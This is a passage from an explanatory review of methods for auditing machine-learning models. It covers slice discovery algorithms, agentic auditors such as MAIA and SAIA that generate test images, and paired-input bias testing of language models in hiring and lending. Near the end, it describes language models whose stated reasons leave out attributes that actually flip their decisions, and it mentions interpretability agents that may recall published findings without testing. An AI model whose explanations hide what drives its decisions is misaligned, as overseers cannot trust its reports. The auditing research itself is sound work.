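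### How to score a search for weak slices

Eyuboglu and colleagues measured success by looking at the ten most typical images in a proposed slice and counting how many belonged to the true one. An algorithm can do well on this measure and still find only a corner of the problem. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, proposed stricter measures. They use "blindspot" for a coherent set of images on which a model does significantly worse. Their measures are:

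- blindspot precision: the share of a proposed slice that lies inside a given true blindspot;
- blindspot recall: the share of a true blindspot that the proposed slices cover, counting only slices whose precision reaches a threshold;
- discovery rate: the share of true blindspots whose recall reaches a threshold;
- false discovery rate: the share of proposed slices that are not precise enough to match any true blindspot.

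Suppose a model fails on zebras, and the test set has 100 photographs of them. An algorithm proposes three slices. The first has 50 photographs, of which 45 show zebras with people. The second has 40, of which 38 show zebras without people. The third has 30, of which 10 show zebras. With both thresholds at 80%, the first two slices match the blindspot, with precisions of 90% and 95%. Together they cover 83 of the 100 zebra photographs, so the algorithm has discovered the blindspot, even though neither slice covers enough of it alone. If the third slice matches no other blindspot, it is a false discovery, and the false discovery rate is one in three.

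Calculating a false discovery rate requires a complete list of the model's blindspots, which doesn't exist for real photographs. Plumb and colleagues therefore generated simple pictures of coloured shapes and trained models to say whether a square was present. They deliberately mislabelled certain combinations in the training data, such as pictures with both a square and a circle. The models were almost always wrong on those combinations and about 99% accurate on everything else. For comparison, the researchers also created blindspots in models trained on photographs, which could have other, unknown blindspots.

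They compared Domino with two earlier algorithms, Barlow and Spotlight, and with their own new algorithm, PlaneSpot. PlaneSpot compresses the target model's internal activity for each image to a point on a plane, adds the model's confidence as a third coordinate, and clusters the resulting points. It then ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, so that large groups with high error rates come first. Unlike Domino, it needs access to the target model's internal activity.

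| | Discovery rate, shapes | False discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

The results on photographs are much worse, even though Plumb and colleagues lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50% for them. The false discovery rates make the algorithms look somewhat better than they are, because they leave out every test in which an algorithm found no blindspot. In both kinds of test, the algorithms did worse when a model had several blindspots or when a blindspot was narrow ("elephants with people" rather than "zebras"). A common failure was merging two blindspots into one slice. These weaknesses matter in practice because a real model can have many faults, and the narrow ones are the hardest for a person to think of.

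The algorithms' settings also made a large difference. The researchers tuned them on models with known blindspots, which an auditor of a real model does not have.

### Newer algorithms

Domino and PlaneSpot encourage coherent slices only indirectly, through clustering. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) made coherence an explicit target. Its algorithm, MCSD, embeds the examples and links each one to its nearest neighbours. The "manifold compactness" of a slice is the number of links between its members divided by the number of members. The links are meant to follow the manifold, the curved surface within a space of many dimensions on which the data lie.

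MCSD gives each example a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ + *λ* Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*q*ᵢⱼ

The first sum is large when the weighted examples have high losses *l*ᵢ, meaning the target model did badly on them. The second is large when they are close neighbours, since *q*ᵢⱼ is 1 if example *j* is among the nearest neighbours of *i* and 0 otherwise. *λ* sets how much coherence counts, and a cap on the total weight keeps the slice small. To find a second slice, the auditor removes the first and repeats the search. Because MCSD needs only losses, it also works for tasks such as locating pedestrians in a street scene, which Domino and PlaneSpot cannot handle.

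Yu and colleagues tested it on 886 settings from the benchmark that came with Domino. The table shows the average share of the ten most typical images that belonged to the true slice:

| Cause of the weak slice | MCSD | Domino | Spotlight | PlaneSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 47.4% | 36.2% | 32.3% | 26.1% |
| Rare subclass | 61.1% | 52.5% | 28.7% | 18.1% |
| Wrong labels | 60.6% | 51.7% | 43.2% | 29.4% |

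PlaneSpot ranks last here, although it ranked first in its creators' own tests. The two sets of tests differ in how they create weak slices and score the results, so a high rank on one benchmark is weak evidence that an algorithm will work on a new model.

On ordinary datasets, MCSD found some plausible weak groups. One model recognised blond hair in 76.4% of the photographs that showed it, but in only 33.8% of those in the slice MCSD returned. The sample images from that slice were all of men. In driving scenes, the sample images from the weak slices for pedestrians and traffic lights were all taken at night. A model that detects toxic comments identified 61.2% of them overall but 25.2% in the weak slice, where most comments were positive about minority groups. These accuracies apply only to the examples MCSD selected, not to all blond men or all night scenes.

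Another approach is to build the explanation into the model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "asymmetry" or "dark skin", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to trace errors. For the misclassified examples, it changes each concept prediction in turn to find which ones most influence the predicted class. It then clusters these examples by the model's scores for those concepts. It names each cluster using the concepts whose alteration would do most to move examples out of it.

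Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets, each with two known weak slices. They measured the share of the ten most typical images that came from the true slice. With concept and class predictors trained together, CB-SLICE scored 83% on birds, 84% on faces, 91% on cats and dogs, and 100% on sums of handwritten digits. Domino scored 62%, 64%, 86% and 41% on the same models.

In the bird photographs, CB-SLICE traced one group of misclassified land birds on lakes to the concept "medium size", which the model had wrongly predicted for them. About 94% of the birds annotated as medium-sized were water birds, and no medium-sized bird on a lake was a land bird. The photographs also had a well-known correlation between water birds and watery backgrounds, but this doesn't fully explain the errors, because the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. An auditor that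 considered only the background would have collected more pictures of land birds on lakes without checking their size.

CB-SLICE can identify only concepts on its list, and it requires concept labels for the training data. It also works only on concept bottleneck models, so an auditor of an ordinary classifier would have to train a separate bottleneck model or build one on top of the classifier, and then show that the two models fail for the same reasons.

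A person can also guide the search. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) start with a few examples from a slice. An algorithm picks further examples, an annotator labels whether each belongs to the slice, and the algorithm updates its estimate of which examples belong. It learns fastest when it picks the examples it classifies with the least confidence. They tested this on online comments, using the internal activity of the language model Llama 3.1 8B to represent them. For comments that readers had reacted to with "disagree", the best version identified membership with 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels, 2% of the 12,504 available.

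That accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how common the slice is. If a fifth of comments belonged to it, a program that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time. Slices defined by mention of an identity, such as "female" or "Christian", were easy to learn from a few hundred labels, probably because their comments share vocabulary. "Disagree" and "sad" were harder, and some versions barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. The experiment also used slices that people had already defined, so it shows how to find more members of a suspected group with little labeling, but not how to discover a group that nobody has suspected.

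### What people conclude from a slice

Most slice discovery algorithms output groups of images and leave a person to interpret them. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested in a controlled study whether people interpret these groups correctly. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and planted no faults in it, so any weak slices arose naturally. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four sets of randomly chosen errors, for 60 groups in all.

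The 15 participants were computer science students with some training in machine learning. Each saw 12 of the 60 sets without knowing which method had produced them. For each set, they looked at 20 images and wrote down one kind of photograph on which the model seemed to do badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". They then marked the images that fitted the description. Three participants saw each set, which gave 180 hypotheses.

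To check a hypothesis, the researchers searched the test photographs for ones that fitted it, whether or not the model had got them right. They used CLIP to rank the candidates and picked out up to 40 matches by hand. They found at least 15 matches, the minimum required, for 136 of the hypotheses. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the matches was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical images of the same object.

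By this standard, 73% of the hypotheses from Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% from PlaneSpot's and 35% from a handful of errors picked at random. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino therefore helped, but more than a quarter of the testable hypotheses people drew from it were wrong.

The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers chose the comparison images. In a second check, they compared the matches with all photographs of the object. In a third, they also changed the search to favour images that fitted the hypothesis better than the object's name alone.

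| Share of hypotheses correct | Main check | Compared with all photographs | With the changed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

Domino came first every time, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage. The main check may still be slightly biased toward Domino, because the check and Domino both use CLIP to measure image similarity.

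Participants found the slices from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors. On average, their hypotheses fitted about 13 of the 20 images from an algorithm's slice and 9 of the 20 random errors. But hypotheses that fitted more images were not noticeably more likely to be correct. The number of fitting images had a rank correlation of 0.08 with the size of the accuracy gap and 0.06 with correctness, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two algorithms.

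People also interpret the same slice differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. One person's interpretation of a slice is weak evidence, even when they are confident. The participants were students looking at familiar objects, and Johnson and colleagues note that specialists such as doctors might interpret slices from their own field better.

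### Why a coherent slice can mislead

Plumb and colleagues give an example of how this happens. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on photographs of zebras with people, so it gets 20 out of 200 wrong. A slice discovery algorithm could return exactly those 20. The slice is coherent, because every photograph in it shows zebras with people, and the model's accuracy on it is zero. Anyone who looks at the slice will conclude that the model cannot recognise zebras when people are present, even though its accuracy on all 200 photographs may be no worse than its average.

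Domino causes the problem by using the model's mistakes to decide which images to include in a slice. Johnson and colleagues ran it with *γ* set to 10. Suppose the model has missed the giraffe in 90% of the photographs in a slice, and two more photographs look equally typical of that slice. The model missed the giraffe in the first and detected it in the second. Under Domino's formula, the first fits the slice better than the second by a factor of (0.9/0.1)¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The top-ranked images in the slice will therefore be almost all errors, however well the model does on other photographs that look the same.

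Making slices more coherent, as MCSD does, doesn't remove this problem, because the algorithm still favours examples with high losses. The hiring study avoided it because its groups didn't depend on the models' decisions. Applicants had stated their race and chosen which positions to apply for, and the researchers counted everyone in each group, including those a model had recommended.

An auditor can use new data to settle whether a slice reflects a real weakness. It first fixes the description, such as "a giraffe with people nearby". It then collects new photographs that fit the description and new photographs of giraffes that don't, choosing them without seeing the model's answers, and compares the error rates. If the true rates are 40% and 20%, the auditor needs about 80 photographs of each kind, according to the sample-size formula given earlier. If the true accuracy is 60%, accuracy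 measured on 40 photographs could easily be off by 15 points in either direction, and accuracy measured on 15 photographs by 25. Some verdicts in Johnson and colleagues' study are therefore probably wrong by chance.

The new photographs also need to represent the whole group, but CLIP tends to return clear, typical views. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of the photographs that CLIP ranked as most typical, compared with 58% of all photographs of broccoli. A random sample of everything that fits the description would be better, although someone has to look through many images to assemble it.

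Confirming that a model does worse on a group does not explain why. A model may fail to recognize broccoli on pizza because of the pizza, or because the pieces are small and half covered in cheese. If these attributes always occur together, more photographs of the same kind will not help determine which one causes the failure. This is one reason some newer auditors create their own test images.

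## AI systems that design image tests for vision models

An auditor that can generate images can separate attributes that always occur together in existing images. To find out why a model misses broccoli on pizza, it could generate large florets on a pizza and small, half-covered pieces on a plain plate. If the model recognises the first and misses the second, the pizza is probably not the cause. The auditor can also edit a photograph to produce paired inputs, two versions that differ, as far as possible, only in the attribute under test. It doesn't need a labelled test set, because it decides what each image is meant to show.

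Since 2024, researchers have used agents to choose which images to make. These agents are language models that write and run programs, read the results and decide what to try next.

### MAIA, the forerunner

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built MAIA, an agent based on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. A user asks MAIA a question, such as when a classifier fails to recognise labradors, and MAIA writes short Python programs to investigate. The programs can find the 15 photographs in a large collection that produce the target's highest outputs, generate images from a text prompt, and edit images from written instructions. They can also ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe what a set of images has in common. The copy doesn't know which hypothesis MAIA is testing, so MAIA's expectations are less likely to bias the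 description.

Most of the evaluation tested descriptions of single neurons, the units inside a network. The researchers built 85 artificial neurons that each respond to a known concept, such as stripes, or a dog when a leash is also present. Online workers saw the true concept beside two descriptions of it and picked the closer one. They preferred MAIA's description in 73% of comparisons with MILAN, an older program that looks only at the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly, and in 53% of comparisons with human experts who had the same tools as MAIA.

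MAIA also helped reduce a classifier's reliance on backgrounds as a shortcut for identifying dog breeds. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained the classifier on four breeds, each usually shown against its own kind of background. On test images with the pairings changed, its accuracy was 73.1%. MAIA tested 50 of the classifier's most informative neurons and kept 22 that seemed to respond to the breed whatever the background. A simple classifier built on those 22 reached 83.7%. A standard statistical method for choosing 22 neurons reached 75.7% using the unbalanced training data. It did better than MAIA only when it could use balanced data, reaching 86.5%.

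The direct search for bias was much more tentative. The researchers asked MAIA to find settings in which ResNet-152, a widely used image classifier, gave a class an unusually low probability. MAIA returned broad categories of failure, which nobody scored. The researchers warn that a person has to supervise MAIA because it draws conclusions from small samples, favours its first idea and sometimes receives images that don't match its instructions.

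### SAIA: an agent that checks its own conclusion

In October 2025, a group that included three of MAIA's creators published an agent designed to catch some of those mistakes. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, call it SAIA and run it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The user names a target model and a concept, such as "suit", and SAIA looks for attributes that raise or lower the target's score when a suit is present:

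1. SAIA studies the photographs that score highest for the concept and lists attributes that might explain the scores.
2. It generates or edits images to test each attribute, for instance by changing the suit's colour.
3. It reads the target's scores, revises its list and runs more tests until it reaches a conclusion.
4. A separate language model receives the conclusion and writes 20 image prompts, ten for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low. All 20 include a suit, but only the first ten include the attribute.
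5. An image generator makes the images and the target scores them. If the two averages are far enough apart, SAIA reports its conclusion. If not, it examines the new images and scores and starts another round.

In a worked example on Li and colleagues' poster, SAIA first concludes that a suit detector relies on corporate settings. This conclusion fails its check, because some office images score low and some images without an office score high. SAIA then tests the camera angle and the sex of the wearer, and concludes that the detector gives higher scores to suits worn by men. This time the sample images that should score high get 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72, and those that should score low get 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17.

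SAIA runs for at most ten rounds, then returns the conclusion that made the most accurate predictions. Most runs end after two to four rounds. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each takes 10 to 20 minutes.

The check in steps 4 and 5 can expose a wrong conclusion, but passing it shows only that the description predicts the scores. If the image generator usually drew men in offices and women elsewhere, "corporate settings" might have passed too. The edits in step 2 are better evidence of cause because they can change the wearer without changing the office.

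### 130 models with planted biases

Like the researchers behind Domino, Li and colleagues tested their auditor on models whose faults they had planted themselves. They built 130 by joining existing models in pairs. In each pair, one model detects an object, such as a bird, and the other detects an attribute, such as a beach. If *O*(*x*) is the object detector's score for image *x*, the combined model outputs:

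- a random number between 0 and 0.1 if there is no bird;
- *O*(*x*) if there is a bird on a beach;
- (1 − *α*) × *O*(*x*) if there is a bird somewhere else.

*α* sets the strength of the planted bias. A bird that would score 0.80 on a beach scores 0.40 elsewhere when *α* is 0.5, and 0.08 when *α* is 0.9. The paper describes *α* inconsistently. The main text calls it a multiplication factor, which would mean a higher *α* weakens the bias, and according to a line in the appendix, an *α* of 1 means no discount. The formula above comes from the poster. It fits the paper's statement that higher values mean stronger reliance, and the appendix's finding that the models' accuracy drops only slightly up to 0.3 and collapses above 0.5.

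The 18 types of planted bias cover the sex of the person in the picture (two types), age (two), the object's colour (five), its material (two), the setting (six) and the object's state, such as whether an umbrella is open. About 30 of the models reverse a common association, such as a tie detector that responds more strongly to ties worn by women. These models test whether SAIA is running experiments or repeating stereotypes.

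The benchmark is easier than a real audit in two ways. Each planted bias is all-or-nothing and can be described exactly in a short phrase, while a real model may respond in varying degrees to several overlapping attributes. SAIA's instructions also suggest where to look. They list contextual and demographic biases among the possibilities, and give the examples of a dog classifier that prefers white dogs and a surfboard classifier that prefers beaches. The planted types include both colours and beaches.

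### What SAIA found in the benchmark

The main measure is a "predictiveness score". A language model turns a description into ten images that should score high and ten that should score low, and the predictiveness score is the share of the 20 on which the target behaves as predicted. SAIA's average rose over successive rounds and approached the score of a correct description of the planted bias. Scores were higher for strong biases (*α* = 0.9) than for weaker ones (*α* = 0.5), and they took more rounds to level off for the weaker ones.

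Part of such a rise can come from repeated attempts. A description that was only as accurate as a coin flip would be right on at least 14 of 20 images about 6% of the time, and the best of ten such descriptions would be right on that many about 45% of the time. To account for this, Li and colleagues ran ten MAIA-type agents, which do not check their conclusions, and kept the highest-scoring description. SAIA still did better, so the feedback between rounds seems to have helped.

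In another test, GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer in meaning to the planted bias. For strong biases, it preferred SAIA's description to each of three alternatives (MILAN's method, one MAIA-style agent and the best of ten) in 59% to 62% of comparisons. The preference was smaller for weaker biases. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the advantage is modest. These rates also don't show how often SAIA's description was correct, because GPT-4 had to choose one even if both were wrong.

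Another ten models had two planted attributes each. Five gave a full score only when both attributes were present ("AND"), and the other five gave a full score when either was present ("OR"). SAIA found both attributes in four of the five AND models but only one of the five OR models. The MAIA-style agent did not find both attributes in any of the ten.

The scores of a bench detector show why OR is harder. Suppose the object detector gives every bench 0.80, *α* is 0.9, and the planted attributes are "wooden" and "on a beach":

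| | Wooden, beach | Wooden, elsewhere | Metal, beach | Metal, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND model | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| OR model | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

An auditor that starts from a wooden bench on a beach and changes one attribute at a time will see the AND model's score fall at each change. The OR model's score will stay the same, so neither attribute will appear to matter unless the auditor changes both at once. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA does poorly on OR models because it stops once it has found one attribute, but that can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the five it found neither. On the bench detector it settled on "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which overlaps with both attributes but names neither. The percentages are rough because there were only five models of each kind, but real models may well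 have several sufficient cues for the same object.

Predictiveness was also lower for biases that go against common associations, though it still improved from round to round. The researchers suspect that the language model's own associations are a cause, which would mean the auditor has some of the same biases as the models it audits. The image generator also contributes, because it almost always draws a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". An auditor that doesn't specify the sex will therefore rarely get an image of a woman in a tie.

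In one experiment, the researchers controlled this tendency by replacing "a person" in SAIA's prompts with "a man" or "a woman" in varying proportions while auditing a tie detector with a planted preference for men. SAIA identified the bias every time but needed more rounds when most of the images showed men. In another experiment, they blanked out half the prompts so that the generator produced unrelated pictures. SAIA noticed the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials and either changed its approach or ignored the bad images.

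### Classrooms and crosswalks

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models in which they had planted no biases. These were CLIP's image encoder, scored by how closely an image matches a phrase such as "a picture of a scientist", and YOLOv8, an object detector which they describe as trained for autonomous driving. According to SAIA, CLIP recognises teachers by classroom backgrounds and scientists by traditional laboratories, and YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and detects bikers best from behind or at 45 degrees.

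The researchers tested five conclusions on real photographs with and without the attribute. The table shows the average scores:

| | Generated, with | Generated, without | Real, with | Real, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP: teacher | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| CLIP: scientist | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| CLIP: wine glass | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| YOLOv8: biker | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
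| YOLOv8: pedestrian | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

In every row, the gap has the same direction on real photographs as on generated images, which is good evidence that the findings are not just products of the image generator. The sizes differ a great deal, with CLIP's gap for wine glasses shrinking from 0.06 to 0.01 on real photographs and YOLOv8's gap for bikers growing from 0.03 to 0.15. Other attributes could account for some of this, since pedestrians away from crosswalks, for example, may be smaller in the frame or half hidden by parked cars.

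Nobody has a complete list of what CLIP and YOLOv8 respond to, so there is no way to calculate how many of their biases SAIA missed or to confirm that it described one correctly. The poster describes the YOLOv8 finding as "side-view walking poses in urban crossing contexts", which combines a pose with a place. Images with both or neither will not show which one matters.

An agent could also guess that classrooms matter for teachers without running any tests. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) similarly reports that scoring agents on whether they reproduce published analyses can hide memorisation and reliance on superficial cues. Checking SAIA's predictions on new images offers some protection, since a wrong guess about the target would usually produce wrong predictions.

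The classroom finding may not be a fault. A photograph of an adult at a desk contains little else to identify a teacher, so the room is reasonable evidence for the caption. The pedestrian finding is more clearly a fault, because a driving system that detects people poorly away from crosswalks is dangerous. SAIA reports such dependencies and leaves the user to judge whether they are faults. It also doesn't examine training data, so it cannot establish where the associations came from.

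### Classifier-to-Bias: testing on photographs from the web

*Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditor that finds its test images instead of generating them. It is meant for someone who has downloaded a classifier but has neither its training data nor any labelled examples. It needs only the model, a written description of the task and the class names.

For each class, a language model lists attributes that might matter and the values they can take. For "birdhouse", one attribute was shape, with the values rectangular, cylindrical and spherical. The language model then writes a caption for each value, and CLIP retrieves the 20 best matches from a collection of 12 million web images. A second version finds the images with Bing instead. A value's bias score is the target model's accuracy on images with that value minus the average of its accuracies on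 the other values. If the target recognised 90% of rectangular birdhouses, 80% of cylindrical ones and 55% of spherical ones, "spherical" would score 55 − 85 = −30 points.

Unlike SAIA, Classifier-to-Bias lists all the attributes it will test before it sees any of the target model's outputs. This lets it test many attributes efficiently, but it can't add tests to follow up on unexpected results.

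Guimard and colleagues compared the system's findings with biases they could measure in two annotated image collections, one of celebrity faces and one of everyday objects. They counted a bias as real if the target's accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between images with and without the attribute. The comparison method, Bias-to-Text, extracts keywords from captions of misclassified images, so it requires labelled data. The table shows the share of real biases each method found. For objects, it shows the results for ResNet-50, one of four classifiers tested.

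| | Right direction | Wrong direction | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, Classifier-to-Bias (Bing) | 12.3% | 6.9% | 80.8% |
| Faces, Classifier-to-Bias (web collection) | 10.8% | 7.8% | 81.5% |
| Faces, Bias-to-Text | 4.5% | 3.1% | 92.3% |
| Objects, Classifier-to-Bias (Bing) | 7.8% | 8.5% | 83.7% |
| Objects, Classifier-to-Bias (web collection) | 11.2% | 11.3% | 77.5% |
| Objects, Bias-to-Text | 2.4% | 2.2% | 95.4% |

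Classifier-to-Bias found more of the known biases than its competitor did, without using any labels. The results overstate its misses, because a bias counted as found only if its wording closely matched the annotation. The "wrong direction" column is more worrying. For objects, when the method found a known bias, about half the time it reported that the classifier did better on the images where it actually did worse.

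Small samples probably explain part of this. With 20 images per caption, each image accounts for five percentage points of accuracy, which is also the threshold for declaring a bias. If a classifier is 80% accurate on both values of an attribute, the two measured accuracies will differ by more than five points by chance in about 55% of comparisons.

Retrieval errors add to the problem. When the researchers searched the annotated faces for combinations of attributes, only slightly more than 40% of CLIP's top matches had the right combination. Classifier-to-Bias treats the caption as the right answer, so if a search for minibuses at night returns some vans, a target model that correctly labels them as vans is marked wrong. The audit reported that ResNet-50 recognises minibuses worse at night, which may be true, but someone would have to check the retrieved photographs to be sure.

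### Generated or retrieved images

An auditor that tests a vision model with generated images controls only the attributes it names, and the image generator determines the rest. *MineTheGap* (2025) describes a search for prompts that lead text-to-image models to keep producing the same few kinds of image even though others would fit. The search found such prompts for several models, including FLUX, which belongs to the model family that SAIA uses for its self-check. A test of "teachers in classrooms" may therefore include only one kind of teacher in one kind of classroom.

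Editing an existing photograph keeps more of the image fixed, if the edit changes only what the auditor asked for. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends changing one concept at a time. It also distinguishes useful edits from adversarial ones, in which barely visible noise flips the prediction but reveals nothing about shortcuts. An edit can also change the right answer. *VLTest* (2026), a method for testing models that answer questions about pictures, filters out variants whose right answer has probably changed before it tests the target model.

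*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) shows how to check whether generated images measure the intended attribute. The researchers trained classifiers for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) with three levels of a planted bias tied to the view from which the X-ray was taken. They then generated a copy of each test image in a different view and counted how often the prediction changed. As a control, they flipped the original images, shifted them slightly or altered their brightness and colour. Predictions changed more often on the generated copies as the planted bias grew stronger, while the rate for the control stayed flat. This shows that the classifiers were reacting to the view rather than to image alterations in general. A generated copy with the view unchanged would be a stricter control, because it would also contain any artefacts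 from the generator.

Retrieved photographs have no such artefacts and show the variety of images that a model will process in use. Their weakness is that attributes vary together. For example, minibuses photographed at night are also more likely to be blurred or lit by headlights. Rare combinations are hard for both approaches because a search may find no examples and a generator may draw them badly. Li and colleagues list rare concepts as a limitation of their method.

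Real and generated images fail in different ways, so they work best together. MAIA described neurons more accurately with both than with either alone. For a bias audit, it makes sense to isolate the attribute with edited images and then measure the size of the effect on a random sample of real ones, because the effect on real images determines whether the bias is a concern.

### Auditors trained to find failures

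*AnyBottle* (2026) adapts MAIA's prompts and tools to label the visual concepts inside a network. Other successors to MAIA train a model specifically for auditing instead of prompting a general-purpose one.

*Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) trains an auditor, AuditDM, to find errors in models that answer questions about images. Given an image, AuditDM writes a harder question about it, a caption for generating a new image, or an instruction for editing the original. The target model and several others then answer the same question about the same image. Reinforcement learning trains the auditor by rewarding it for tests on which the target disagrees with the other models. In 20,000 attempts against PaliGemma2-3B, a small Google model, 91.1% of the trained auditor's tests exposed a real error, compared with 21.4% for the same system without training. The auditor also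 found areas, including counting and colour recognition, where the 28-billion-parameter version of PaliGemma2 did worse than the 3-billion-parameter one.

The reward depends on the assumption that the target is rarely right when all the other models are wrong. Liu and colleagues checked the errors behind the 91.1% with two stronger models, and with people where those two disagreed. That check can remove false alarms, but it can't find mistakes that the target shares with all the other models, because the auditor gets no reward for finding them.

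Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, kept real photographs and trained only the questioner. Its reward for a question is roughly

*D* × *V* × (1 − *C*) − (1 − *V*)

where *V* is 1 if the question is valid and 0 if not, *C* is 1 if the target answers correctly and 0 if not, and *D* is larger for questions unlike earlier ones. Without *D*, the questioner could find one weakness and ask about it for ever. A separate model decides whether a question is valid and whether the answer is right. For the final evaluation, Jain and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and compared it with human annotators, who agreed with it on 80% of the verdicts about validity and 75% of those about failure. Some of the reported failures are therefore likely to be the judge's mistakes.

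A high success rate for one of these auditors measures how well it searches, not how often the target fails in ordinary use. The failures also tend to involve skills, such as reading a clock. A list of such failures is not evidence of bias unless it also shows that the target misreads clocks more often when some attribute is present.

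## Testing language models with paired inputs

Economists tested employers with paired inputs long before anyone tested AI models this way. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026).

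Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, built a program called Aequitas that tests classifiers with paired inputs. The user names the sensitive attributes, such as sex, and decides how large a change in output matters. Aequitas then draws random inputs, changes only the sensitive attributes in each, and records an input as "discriminatory" if the output changes too much. It looks for more by changing the other features of those inputs one unit at a time, since similar inputs usually get similar outputs. In tests on six classifiers, up to 70% of the inputs that Aequitas generated were discriminatory, although this is not the share of real applicants affected. Retraining the classifiers on the discriminatory inputs it had found cut the share of such inputs by up to 94%.

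Aequitas suits tables of data, where changing an applicant's sex means changing one entry. In a résumé, sex can show in the name, the pronouns and the membership of a women's society, so changing it means rewriting the text. Many paired audits of language models have only swapped names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) lists several of these, along with an audit that varied people's demographics across 70 kinds of decision. In all this work, people chose the attributes to vary. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used language models both to propose the attributes and to rewrite the text.

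### Counting flipped decisions

Suppose an auditor sends a target model 2,500 loan applications in two versions each. One version says that the applicant belongs to a minority religion and the other says a majority religion. With invented counts, the results might be:

| | Majority version approved | Majority version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Minority version approved | 1,400 | 230 |
| Minority version rejected | 137 | 733 |

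The model approves 65.2% of the minority versions and 61.5% of the majority versions, a shift of 3.7 percentage points. All of that shift comes from the 367 pairs in which the decision flipped. If religion made no difference, a flip would be equally likely in either direction, and the 367 would split roughly in half. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that. If *b* pairs flip one way and *c* the other, the statistic is

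(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 93² / 367 ≈ 23.6

A single test at the 5% level requires a value above 3.84. Chance alone would produce 23.6 or more about once in 800,000 tests.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the two approval rates came from 2,500 unrelated applicants each, the equivalent statistic would be only 7.4, because differences between the applicants would add noise. An auditor that tests 84 attributes and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a value of about 11.8, so only the paired comparison would be significant.

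Gao and colleagues applied McNemar's test to 14 language models that each screened 24,024 pairs of job applications. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, called back only the applicant with a White name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with a Black name in 443. Its callback rate was 2.1 percentage points higher for White names, and McNemar's statistic was about 186.

A language model that answers with some randomness, like the models Arcuschin and colleagues tested, can also give different decisions on two identical applications. These flips go in both directions equally often, so they don't create a false bias, but a single flipped pair doesn't prove bias either.

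### From 30 inputs to a list of biases

The pipeline that Arcuschin and colleagues built needs only black-box access and a set of task inputs, such as résumés. It looks for attributes that change the target model's decisions but rarely appear among the reasons the model gives. It works as follows:

1. The pipeline embeds the inputs, clusters them into ten groups and picks three representative inputs from each group.
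2. A language model, OpenAI's o3, reads those 30 inputs and proposes attributes that might sway a decision. For each attribute, it writes one instruction for adding it to a text and one for removing it. It never sees the target model's answers.
3. A cheaper model follows the instructions and writes two versions of each input.
4. Another model rates up to 100 pairs per attribute, from 1 to 5, on how well they isolate the attribute. The pipeline discards the attribute if fewer than 75% of the pairs score 4 or 5.
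5. The target model decides on the original inputs and writes out its reasoning. If more than 30% of these texts cite the attribute as a reason, the pipeline drops it.
6. The target model decides on both versions of about 200 inputs. The pipeline counts the flips and drops the attribute if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of the flipped cases.
7. The pipeline runs McNemar's test. If the result is not yet clear, it adds more inputs, doubling the number at each stage, and repeats step 6.

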